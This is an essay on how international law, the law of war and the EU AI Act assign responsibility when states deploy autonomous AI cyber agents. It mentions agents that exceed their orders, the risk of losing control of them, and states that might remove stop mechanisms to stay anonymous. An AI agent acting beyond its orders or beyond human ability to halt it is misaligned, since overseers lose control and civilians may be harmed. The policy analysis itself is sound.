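International law also requires states to take reasonable steps to prevent activities on their territory from seriously harming other countries. Under rules that the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001, a state is responsible for its officials' official acts even when they exceed their orders. It would be odd if a state could escape responsibility because its software exceeded its orders. A contractor's acts, however, may not count as the state's if they clearly went beyond the mission, which gives a state one more reason to have a contractor run the agent.

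In war, attackers must also distinguish military targets from civilian ones and take precautions to spare civilians. The HACCA researchers suggest that if the risk of losing control of an agent is high enough, using it could be unlawful in itself, because the attacker could not confidently direct it at a military target. Many states must review new weapons for such problems before using them. These rules do not cover most spying, which is probably what states will first use agents for.

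Rules made for AI companies don't cover much of this. Gardhouse and colleagues find that the EU's AI Act gives relatively little attention to malicious misuse, although the accompanying code of practice for model developers requires extensive precautions against it. They also describe a "many hands" problem, in which responsibility for an agent is spread across the companies that supply the model, build the system and deploy it. The Act excludes systems used only for military or national security purposes. After a disaster, regulators might therefore find it easier to pursue the company whose model an adversary misused than the adversary itself.

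All these rules depend on someone proving who launched the agent, and on the culprit having something to lose. The United States charged six Russian military intelligence officers in 2020 over NotPetya and other attacks, but Russia has not handed them over. The HACCA paper suggests that governments consider strict liability for the riskiest operations, so that a victim wouldn't have to show that the sender was careless. A state that expected others to identify its agents would then have a financial reason to build in a way to stop them. A state that expected to stay anonymous would have more reason to remove anything traceable, which might include a stop mechanism that only the agent's maker could operate.
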